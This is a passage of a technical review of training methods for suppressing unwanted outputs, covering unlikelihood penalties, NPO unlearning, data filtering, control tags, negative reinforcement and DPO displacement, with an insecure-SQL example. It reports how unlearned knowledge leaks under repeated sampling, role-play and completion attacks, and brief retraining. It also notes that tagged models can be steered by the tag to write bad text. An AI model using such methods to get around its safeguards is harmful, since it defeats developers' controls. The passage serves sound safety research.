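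Penalizing an answer's tokens often leads the model to give the same answer in different words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked probabilities during training and found that under NPO, the exact answer became less likely while close paraphrases stayed likely. *ReLearn* (2025) found that NPO could make the second most likely token the most likely, as in the worked example above. Gradient ascent eventually spread probability over random tokens.

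*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) explains the paraphrases with a simpler calculation, in which the other tokens share the probability that the penalized token loses, in proportion to what they already had. This probably understates the problem, because in the worked example `'{}'` was 3 times as likely as `?` before the penalty and about 4 times as likely afterward.

A model can also still produce the answer it was trained to forget. Many benchmarks test a model by always taking its most likely token, while deployed models usually sample. If a bad answer has a 1% chance, a user who asks 64 times has a 47% chance of seeing it at least once. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on three benchmarks and found that leakage rose sharply with the number of samples for nearly every existing method, including NPO. Once a model sampled the first sensitive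 token, it often produced the rest with high confidence. The standard tests ranked the methods in roughly the right order but underestimated how much all of them leaked.

Some apparent leaks may be guesses. In one example, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that had changed from 666 to 669. The NPO model produced the right number in one of 64 samples, but so did a model retrained without the relevant data. Developers running this kind of test need a similar control model to know how many apparent leaks to expect by chance.

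The paper's own method resembles the sequence-level penalty. Each round of training samples answers from the current model and adds those that leak the most to the set of data the model should forget. On TOFU, the resulting model leaked almost nothing in 128 samples per question.

Deliberate attacks recover far more. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) applied NPO to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove 1% of the TOFU data, then tried eight types of attack, such as role-play and asking the model to complete a passage. The NPO model seemed to have forgotten the data in response to plain questions, but the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model.

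Further training can undo the effect too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that unlearning mostly changed the few directions in which a model's internal activations vary the most and left the rest nearly intact. Brief retraining tended to restore the changed directions, which made the unlearning easy to reverse.

These results matter more for an obscure exploit that the model should be unable to produce than for SQL injection, where the developer may only want a lower default probability. None of this evidence suggests that a penalty alone can remove the ability to produce an exploit. The evaluations mostly tested gradient ascent and NPO on facts, so it's unclear how similar the results would be for an unlikelihood penalty on a coding habit.

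### Choosing the tokens and the weight

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes the most directly relevant method, SafeCoder. It starts with pairs of functions that do the same job, one vulnerable and one fixed. A program compares the two and marks the tokens that differ, about 9% of the total. SafeCoder applies the next-token loss to the marked tokens in the fixed version and the unlikelihood loss to those in the vulnerable version. It masks all other tokens.

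The researchers searched 145 million public code changes for security fixes and confirmed each fix by running a code analyzer on the versions before and after it. After cleaning, this produced only 465 before-and-after pairs. An existing dataset brought the total to 1,268, which they mixed with 5 to 12 times as many ordinary training examples. The resulting models wrote significantly more secure code than models trained only on the ordinary examples, and remained about as useful.

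In the database example, the comparison would mark `'%s'` and also the later `% name`, which inserts the user's input. Penalizing `% name` is questionable because the penalty affects the model only after it has written `'%s'`, when most alternatives are broken code. Penalizing only the first difference between the two lines, together with the ordinary loss on the whole safe line, may work better.

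Penalizing every token of a bad answer is riskier, since most of those tokens are fine. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) states that penalizing confident, trivial tokens such as punctuation makes the loss and gradients explode. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to the factor $p_c/(1-p_c)$, which grows without limit. But that factor multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which sum to only $1-p_c$, so the total upward push on their logits is $p_c$, which cannot exceed 1.

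The loss grows without bound as $p_c$ approaches 1, and a computer that rounds $p_c$ to 1 will divide by zero. *Pivot-SD* (2026) avoids this by capping the probability slightly below 1. Even with the cap, the loss pushes hardest against the tokens with the highest probability, and in a fluent answer many of these are commas, brackets and word endings. *Pivot-SD* therefore penalizes only selected tokens in a failed answer and does not penalize the answer's valid steps.

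There is no standard weight, as the successful values range from 1 to 1,000. A reasonable approach is to try weights that differ by a factor of ten and look for the smallest one that works. Li and colleagues did this when they penalized words that their chatbot used too often:

| Penalty weight | Share of output from the most common words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 49.1% | 11.4 |
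| 1 | 48.3% | 11.4 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 11.9 |
| 100 | 43.0% | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 14.4 |
| Human text | 40.0% | |

Only the largest weight made the model's output match human text, and it also had the largest downside. Li and colleagues also scaled each word's penalty by how much the model overused it, so the penalty disappeared once the word's frequency was normal. A developer could similarly scale the penalty for tokens that are sometimes legitimate.

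A retain loss helps limit the damage, and at a moderate weight it can also improve forgetting. In the 10% TOFU test, forgetting with NPO improved as the retain weight rose from 0 to 2, then worsened as it rose to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the structure of answers while NPO removes the specific facts.

Rising perplexity on ordinary text is an early sign of an excessive penalty, but perplexity can rise only slightly even when the damage is serious. When Welleck and colleagues penalized a random 90% of the tokens that their model generated, perplexity rose only from 24.6 to 26.5, but the number of different words in the model's output fell by half. Repetition did not improve, although penalizing a random 10% had reduced it by 41%.

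The learning rate also matters. When Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a sequence-level penalty at the same learning rate as their other methods, the model produced strings such as "blind blind blind blind", and they had to reduce the rate tenfold. In a coding model, similar damage might first appear as code that doesn't run, which a security scanner could count as an improvement. SafeCoder discarded programs that failed to compile before calculating the share that was secure, and separately tested whether the models could still write working code.

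## Filtering, tagging and reweighting bad text

Unlikelihood penalties, filtering and reweighting are different ways to set how much a piece of bad text counts in training. A control tag keeps the text at full weight but changes its context.

Penalties fit on the same scale if the weight can depend on $p$, the probability that the model currently gives the bad token:

| Treatment of a bad token | Weight on its next-token loss |
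|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| Control tag | 1, after the "bad" tag |
| Reweighting | Between 0 and 1 |
| Filtering or masking | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | −1 |
| Unlikelihood | $-p/(1-p)$ |

The last row holds because the gradient of $-\log(1-p)$ equals the gradient of $-\log p$ multiplied by $-p/(1-p)$.

### Five alternatives to the standard loss

Korbak and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison of labels in the text with changes to the loss. They pretrained small models on the same kind of data with the standard loss and with five alternatives. An automatic scorer gave each segment $x^i$ (a sentence or a line of code) a reward $R$, higher for more acceptable text. Most methods used a threshold $t$ to separate good segments from bad.

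| Method | Loss for one document |
|---|---|
| Standard | $-\sum_i \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ |
| Filtering | The standard loss if the document's average $R$ is above $t$, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional training | $-\sum_i \log p(c^i, x^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i})$ |
| Unlikelihood | $-\sum_{R(x^i)>t} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}) - \alpha \sum_{R(x^i)\le t} \sum_j \log\big(1-p(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\big)$ |
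| Reward-weighted regression | $-\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression | $-\alpha\sum_{i,j} e^{(R(x^i)-V^i_j)/\beta} \log p(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\big(V^i_j-R(x^i)\big)^2$ |

*Conditional training* puts a control tag $c^i$ in front of each segment $i$. In advantage-weighted regression, a segment's weight depends on whether its reward is higher or lower than $V^i_j$, the model's own running estimate of the reward.

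The conditional loss includes the tags, so the model learns to predict the "bad" tag as well as to respond to it. The same setup led Enkhbayar's model to write its own warnings. Korbak and colleagues avoided the problem during generation by starting every text with the "good" tag and setting the probability of the "bad" tag to zero. They also left 1% of training segments untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

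### What the comparison found

The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three target behaviors were offensive language, personal data such as names and phone numbers, and Python code that violates the style guide PEP 8. Each model then wrote 4,096 texts without a prompt, and the researchers scored them with the same tools that had supplied the rewards. (A model could therefore do well partly by learning what the scorer misses.)

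The last two columns show the models' scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further fine-tuning. An untrained network of the same size scored 53.4.

| Method | Effect on unwanted text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Best on toxicity and personal data, second on code style | 71.4 | 72.5 |
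| Filtering | Best on code style, strong on the others | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Large drop in toxicity, slight drop in the others | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | Slight | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | Slight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also matched or slightly beat the standard model at predicting the last word of a passage, while a model trained with unlikelihood to reduce toxicity did very badly on that test.

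The settings make the weak results for reward weighting less surprising. In the toxicity task, $R$ runs from −1 to 0 and $\beta$ was 1, so even the most offensive sentence kept 37% of its normal weight. For personal data, $\beta$ was 10 and the reward was a count per character, which left nearly every weight above 0.9 and hardly changed training from the standard method. Korbak and colleagues chose $\beta$ by testing several configurations, so stronger reweighting presumably had other drawbacks, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of setting the weight of bad text to, say, 0.05.

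The two weighted methods' low GLUE scores in the toxicity task may also be due to batch size. Those models used batches of 1,024, compared with 64 for all the others, so they received a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens. In the personal-data task, where they used batches of 64, most of the deficit disappeared.

The coding results favor filtering. The model trained on filtered data wrote the fewest style violations and was the only one to match the standard model on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, when given 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better on HumanEval than filtering or either weighted method, and unlikelihood was consistently the worst. Filtering did worst at matching the predictions of a much stronger model, on both code and personal data, but for a coding assistant this matters less than solving the problem.

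### Attacks on the trained models

The researchers also had another language model, InstructGPT, search over ten rounds for prompts that would make the models produce the unwanted text. Conditional training and filtering resisted these prompts well on average. Unlikelihood was by a wide margin the most robust method on toxicity, but the least robust on personal data.

This difference could come from how a penalty redistributes probability. If the loss penalizes one surname or one digit of a phone number, the most likely replacements are other surnames and other digits, which are also personal data, while the most likely replacement for an insult may be a harmless word. The penalty also covered every token in a bad segment, so it lowered the probability of many ordinary words. SafeCoder's method of penalizing only the tokens that differ between vulnerable and fixed code might have worked better,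 but this experiment didn't test it.

No method made the models safe against a persistent attacker, since average scores were still getting worse after ten rounds. The averages can also hide bad individual cases. On personal data, the most effective prompt listed against the conditional model was a row of numbered email addresses. It scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the most effective prompt listed against the standard model.

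### Adding the tags late

Korbak and colleagues tested whether the methods need to start at the beginning of pretraining by switching standard models to each alternative loss halfway through, or with a tenth of the data left. Starting early worked better on all three tasks. For personal data, the final score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags only near the end. The model with tags throughout took ten rounds of attack to leak as much as a late-tagged model did after one.

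This comparison is somewhat unfair to late tagging. The late models were trained on fewer tagged examples, and adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary made it worse for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. Late training could also do better in a larger model that has already learned the concepts the tags stand for. Tice and colleagues, for example, found that documents about well-behaved AI worked nearly as well when introduced late.

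### Later tests on larger models

These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on a modern one, though several later experiments test parts of it.

Control tags have continued to work reasonably well. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2, where tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results for toxicity. Harmfulness tags also helped in Maini and colleagues' models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels documents with their web addresses instead of a quality score. Starting a text with Wikipedia's address then made the model's output less toxic on the test that Korbak and colleagues used. The address also reduced toxicity in a model trained without such labels, but by less.

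In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object that a model trained on tagged text has still learned to write the bad text, so someone with access to the weights can find the tag and use it to generate that text. They instead tested masking and unlikelihood on OLMo 1B, whose original training data contained little toxic text. For the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining, they replaced about 5% of the data with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. They gave toxic sentences the full loss in one model, no loss in a second and an unlikelihood loss in a third. A fourth model saw only the harmless sentences.

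The model trained with the full loss wrote significantly more toxic text. Models trained with masking or unlikelihood largely avoided this, and their internal activations separated toxic from harmless comments better than those of the full-loss model. Filtering didn't improve recognition. This is a good argument for masking over filtering when training a code reviewer, which has to spot injectable queries without writing them. It also suggests that the poor result for masking in the experiment by Minder and colleagues is less general than it looked, although recognizing toxicity is easier than following a constitution.

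Masking had one clear advantage over the unlikelihood penalty. Perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 17.1 with masking and 17.9 with the penalty, compared with 17.2 for training on harmless sentences only. Wang and colleagues had already restricted the penalty to sentences that were almost certainly toxic, because penalizing borderline ones did more damage. If a harmless sentence is mislabeled as toxic, masking only keeps the model from learning from it, while a penalty teaches the model to avoid it.

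Filtering looks much stronger when the goal is to keep a model from learning a subject at all. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either dropped whole documents or replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder and excluded them from the loss. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered model. Both gaps grew with model size.

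The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model, although earlier work on toxicity found that removing bad text makes refusals harder to teach. So for an obscure exploit, removing the relevant tokens before pretraining is probably the best of these methods. It's less useful for SQL injection, which a coding assistant needs to understand.

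### A smaller weight on one kind of text

Fractional weights can also have effects outside the text they apply to. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether claims were true. Each claim came in several framings, such as an appeal to authority or sensational language. To make the model more gullible about one framing, they cut the weight on correctly labeled false claims in that framing to 0.3 and left all other weights at 1.

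The table shows the change in the average probability of accepting a false claim, relative to a model with no reduced weights. The changes were calculated from the paper's results.

| Framing with the reduced weight | Change in that framing | Change in the other framings |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | +0.053 | +0.047 to +0.056 |
| Consensus | +0.018 | +0.014 to +0.018 |
| Emotional | −0.019 | −0.029 to −0.022 |
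| Prestige | +0.024 | +0.023 to +0.028 |
| Sensationalist | +0.033 | +0.031 to +0.035 |

In every row, the change was about as large in the other framings as in the targeted one, although De Lima and colleagues describe the shifts as localized with some spillover. Reducing the weight of a similar number of randomly chosen false claims had a bigger effect, raising acceptance by 0.109 overall. The direction isn't dependable either, since Mistral-7B became less likely to accept false claims as the weight fell.

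The models were only slightly better than chance at the task, so small changes in training may have had unusually large effects. Still, a developer who reduces the weight of insecure queries in, say, forum posts should not assume that the effect will be limited to forum posts. Some spillover would be welcome, because the aim is to make insecure queries rarer everywhere. But spillover would be a problem if the same posts were the main source of correct answers about databases.

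### Training only on penalized wrong answers

Negative weights are now routine in reinforcement learning on math and code, where a program can check each answer. The model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. To separate these two effects, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, using only the correct answers in one run and only the wrong answers in another. The table gives the share of test problems solved at least once.

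| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Reward correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalize wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with a standard method (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their normal weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

A model that never trained on a correct answer did about as well as one trained with a standard method. To see how, take a wrong answer that consists of a single token $c$. The loss is simply its probability, $p_c$, so the softmax rates used earlier for the unlikelihood penalty give the logit changes directly:

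$$\Delta a_c = -p_c(1-p_c) \qquad\qquad \Delta a_j = p_c\,p_j$$

This is the unlikelihood push multiplied by $1-p_c$, which corresponds to a weight of $-p_c$ on the scale above. The extra factor matters for tokens that are almost certain, such as commas and brackets. At a probability of 99%, unlikelihood lowers the token's logit by 0.99, but this loss lowers it by only 0.01. This loss can therefore make a wrong answer less likely without much damage to the model's grammar.

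The lost probability again goes mostly to whatever was already likely. That seems bad for the database example, where the runner-up was another insecure token. But here the model writes its own training answers, so it sometimes writes the runner-up too and gets a penalty for it. The last column adds up the average effect of both penalties:

| Next token | Probability | Logit change from penalizing `'%s'` only | Logit change from penalizing every insecure answer |
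|---|---|---|---|
| `'%s'` (insecure) | 60% | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| `'{}'` (insecure) | 30% | +0.18 | −0.03 |
| `?` (safe) | 10% | +0.06 | +0.09 |

With both penalties, only the safe token gains probability. Penalizing everything insecure the model writes has the same effect, on average, as lowering the combined probability of all the insecure tokens, but it doesn't require listing them.

This depends on using the model's own answers. The loss that Zhu and colleagues actually ran divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. A rare token therefore gets a large downward push whenever it appears in a wrong answer, as in gradient ascent, and the average push is small only because the token seldom appears. A developer who puts a constant negative weight on a fixed file of insecure queries loses that protection, because the file can repeat the same unlikely line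 many times.

Performance declined after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone, even when the model trained on its own answers. Adding rewards at a tenth of the normal weight prevented this decline. The experiments covered only two Qwen models, both already strong at math.

### Which wrong answers teach the most

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that the most useful wrong answers are plausible ones, or *near misses*. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers, both with the ordinary next-token loss. They chose between the options in a multiple-choice question by subtracting the second copy's log-probability for each option from the first copy's.

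This raised accuracy to 81%, compared with 66% for the copy trained on correct answers alone and 60% for the original model. Most of the improvement came between 64 and 128 wrong examples, which added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct examples typically added less than 1. Wrong options from the same question worked better than answers to other questions, and those worked better than unrelated text. But even unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, so part of the gain can't come from learning about specific errors.

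The result is about recognizing wrong answers. The second copy learned to produce them, and the combined system can't easily generate text. A developer could use the same idea to build a detector for insecure code, but wouldn't want to release the copy trained on that code.

Di and colleagues tested near misses in training that does produce a usable model. They reversed the reward in reinforcement learning to train a separate model that writes well-organized math solutions with wrong answers. They then used these solutions as the rejected answers in preference optimization on three models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. Average accuracy across seven tests rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The averages printed in the paper are too low because the sum of the seven scores was divided by eight. Using ordinary wrong answers as the rejected answers lowered accuracy by 0.6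 to 4.4 points. The gains are small and could partly be noise, but there is better evidence that carelessly chosen negative examples can do harm.

A natural near miss for insecure code is a database query that works, looks professional and differs from the safe version only in how it inserts the user's input. Broken or obviously bad code would mostly teach the model to avoid broken code.

### From wrong math answers to unwanted behavior

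Results from math carry over best when the model can already produce a good alternative. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 97% of the test problems within 256 attempts, so penalizing wrong answers could shift probability to correct ones. A developer can check for this by sampling many answers from the model before fine-tuning it. If parameterized queries appear regularly, penalizing insecure answers may be enough, but if nearly every answer is insecure, the model probably needs safe examples as well.

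It also matters where in a text the fault lies. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long math solutions with wrong final answers. The model then scored 42% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math contest, compared with 53% after training on correct solutions and 10% for the standard chat version. Wrong solutions evidently contain many good steps, and Yang and colleagues got better results by reducing or reversing the penalty on those steps. Insecure code is similar, since most of the program around the query is fine. An insult or a working exploit has much less worth keeping, so the benefits of training on wrong math solutions are a poor reason to train on either.

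Unwanted behavior is also harder to score. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) notes that safety has no equivalent of a known correct answer, and uses a reward with five parts. One part gives points for answering sensitive but acceptable requests, since a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. The developer of a coding model would similarly need to reward code for working as well as for being secure.

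Penalizing a model's behavior can work when the score used to detect bad behavior is accurate enough. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) describes models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that became more willing to make harmful web searches while learning to answer questions. Subtracting points when a search produced internal activations similar to those of harmful searches restored the original level of safety, with little loss of accuracy. The training questions were all harmless, but roughly a tenth of the searches were similar enough to harmful ones to trigger the penalty.

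Finally, a math problem counts as solved if one of 256 attempts is correct, but even one working exploit in that many attempts is a failure. Penalties on the model's own answers are weak against rare behavior because the model seldom produces it during training. If an exploit appears in 1% of answers and the model writes eight answers per request, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 92% of requests will produce no exploit to penalize. A developer would have to use prompts that trigger the exploit more often.

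## Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers

*Preference optimization* trains a model on examples that each contain a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The preferred answer shows what should replace the rejected one, which a penalty alone does not. For the coding assistant, an example could be a request to look up a user, a parameterized query and a query that pastes in the user's input. The best-known method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human ratings.

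The DPO loss can fall without the preferred answer becoming more likely. In one experiment, training a model to refuse harmful requests cut its refusal rate by more than half.

### What the loss measures

For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

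The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model, usually made after supervised fine-tuning. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since that copy was made. NPO is the same loss without the preferred answer, and it also takes $p_{\text{ref}}$ from a frozen copy.

Let $R$ be the first fraction divided by the second. The loss then simplifies to $\log(1 + R^{-\beta})$. It starts at 0.693, when $R$ is 1, and falls as $R$ grows. Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down with equal strength. This push weakens as $R$ grows.

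The setting $\beta$ controls how soon the push weakens. With $\beta = 1$, the push drops to a tenth of its initial strength when $R$ reaches 19. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, $R$ has to reach about 6 trillion. A change of 34% per token over 100 tokens is enough to get there, because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens. Still, DPO can keep pushing long after the model has learned to tell the two answers apart.

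The loss depends only on $R$, so it cannot distinguish between these two outcomes:

| | Safe query (preferred) | Insecure query (rejected) | Any other answer | $R$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 60% | 6% | 34% | 5 | 0.616 |
| Outcome B | 20% | 2% | 78% | 5 | 0.616 |

Outcome B is an example of likelihood displacement, since the preferred answer loses probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Whether Outcome B is benign or catastrophic depends on what the other 78% of answers contain.

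### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Outcome B is possible for one-token answers only because training can't change each logit separately. If it could, the step would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's and leave the others alone, like the margin loss that Noji and Takamura tested. A model computes all its logits from one internal vector. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, and its logit is the dot product of $W_z$ and the internal vector. Razin and colleagues show that a DPO step moves the internal vector in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which also changes the logit of every other token whose vector is not orthogonal to that direction.

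Suppose a single number represents each token's meaning, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never", a stronger "No", at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector by −1 − (−2) = +1, toward "Yes". The example keeps the token vectors fixed, and the starting probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Position | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
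| No (preferred) | −1 | 85% | 68% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Yes | +1 | 5% | 29% | 76% |

Each step multiplies the odds of "No" against "Never" by 2.7, so the loss keeps improving while both probabilities fall.

Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on one prompt at a time, asking whether it agreed with a statement, and averaged the results over ten prompts. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 65% to 44%, while "yes" and "Yeah" became more likely. These are the largest falls at any point in training, so the final models may have been less affected.

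A large fall in the preferred answer's probability can also be harmless, so a developer can't judge displacement by its size alone. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of the same word, such as lowercase "yes".

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a separate model classified each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over harmful answers. If both answers were of the same type, a general-purpose scoring model selected the preferred one.

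The chat models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell similarly on new requests. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred answer, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer:

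$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2 = S^+ \cdot (S^- - S^+)$$

The score is zero if the two sums are equal and strongly negative if the rejected answer's sum points in a very different direction. A higher score predicts more displacement. Calculating it takes one pass through the data and no training.

The researchers tested the score on ordinary chat data by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Groups with higher scores consistently showed more displacement, while the preferred answers in low-scoring groups became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so two answers can be worded differently and still be similar enough to the model to cause it.

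For the refusal data, they adjusted the score for length, since longer rejected answers tend to score higher. They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when they kept more.

The usual alternative is to add an SFT term, $-\lambda \log p(y^+ \mid x)$, which penalizes the model when the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the table of outcomes, $-\log p(y^+ \mid x)$ is 0.51 for outcome A and 1.61 for outcome B, so the added term favors A. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals but increased refusals less than filtering did.

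The likely reason is that the SFT term doesn't change what the model learns from the pairs. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have high scores, so filtering left a larger share of pairs that contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. Adding the SFT term keeps the other pairs too, and when both answers are harmful, it trains the model to write the preferred one. A developer who already has refusal labels could probably get much of the benefit of filtering by dropping every pair in which both answers have the same label.

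Filtering discards most of the data, which some researchers consider wasteful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that ambiguous pairs can still contain useful information even if they don't suit a loss like DPO's. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and reports better results on general chat data than DPO with an SFT term. But displacement is often benign in general chat, and ambiguous pairs seem less worth the risk when training a prohibition.

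### The squeezing effect in longer answers

When two answers begin with the same tokens, those tokens cancel out of the loss. After the answers diverge, each token of the rejected answer appears in a context that the preferred answer never reaches. Training then lowers that token's probability by gradient ascent on its loss, so the squeezing effect described earlier can move probability to the most likely alternative, especially if the token was already unlikely.

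Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for the effect in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the preferred and rejected answers during DPO, along with paraphrases, unrelated answers and random sentences. All of them became less likely. To find where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). Supervised fine-tuning had raised the preferred answer's log-probability only from −130 to −90.

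Squeezing can make a model repeat phrases or strengthen a habit it already has. For example, a developer training a coding assistant might take the rejected queries from another model's unusual insecure code. If the assistant's own most likely query is insecure in a more ordinary way, squeezing could make that query even more likely.

Ren and Sutherland use squeezing to explain why DPO often works better on answers the model wrote, since those are less likely to be improbable. In the refusal experiment, however, the pairs came from the models being trained, and refusals still fell. DPO on human-labeled answers from various other models caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. Using the model's own answers reduces one cause of displacement, but it doesn't help if the two answers are too similar.

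A rejected answer can also be too easy. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the model can already reject an answer easily. The loss is small by then, but training often still pushes the answer's probability down too strongly.

Ren and Sutherland propose running supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The method makes sense for general chat, where the rejected answer is often reasonable too. It is a poor choice for a prohibited behavior such as an exploit, because it trains the model to produce the behavior before trying to remove it.

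Newer methods mostly change the loss:

- DPO-Positive, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists among earlier fixes, prevents the preferred answer from losing probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead adds a gate to the gap between the two answers.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. The new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks, but most of the tests used one model and one dataset.
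- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to a small number of outlier tokens and adds a term that mainly corrects unlikely tokens.
- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and changes the optimization to account for this.

No fix for displacement has become standard, and *Suan* (September 2026) still described it as a structural problem with this family of losses. Even with a perfect fix, a model would not learn to refuse from a pair in which both answers are refusals, so choosing good pairs should come first.

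### Can a rejected answer teach the model something?

Developers often use a model's worst failures as rejected answers, and these can contain information that the model didn't have before, such as a leaked password or an obscure exploit. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model can learn such information and use it elsewhere. Pythia-160M, a small open model, had to write passwords of 16 tokens, each chosen from 26 possibilities. Every prompt started with either "regular" or "reverse":

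| Phase | Training after "regular" | Training after "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write random passwords | None |
| 2 | Prefer random passwords to 2,560 fixed ones (DPO) | None |
| 3 | Continue both tasks | Write 95% of the fixed passwords |

The test used the other 5% of the fixed passwords, which had appeared only as rejected answers. If the model had learned nothing usable from them, it would give each of their tokens a probability of 1 in 26, or about 3.8%, after "reverse". It gave them about 4.3% on average, which is 13% higher. The difference was statistically significant over eight training runs.

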